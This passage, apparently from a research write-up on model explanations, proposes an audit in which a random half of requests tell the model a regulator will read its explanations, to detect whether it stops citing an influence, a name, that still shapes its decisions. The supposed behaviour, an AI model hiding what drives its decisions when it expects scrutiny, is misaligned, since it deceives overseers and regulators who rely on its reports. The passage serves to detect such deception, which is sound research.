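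None of these tests shows that a model is deliberately hiding an influence. Stronger evidence would come from a model that reports the influence accurately in some settings but omits it when disclosure has consequences. In a random half of the requests, an auditor could tell the model that a regulator will read its explanations. If the name affected decisions equally in both halves but the model cited it less often in the half that mentioned the regulator, that mention would have changed what the model disclosed.
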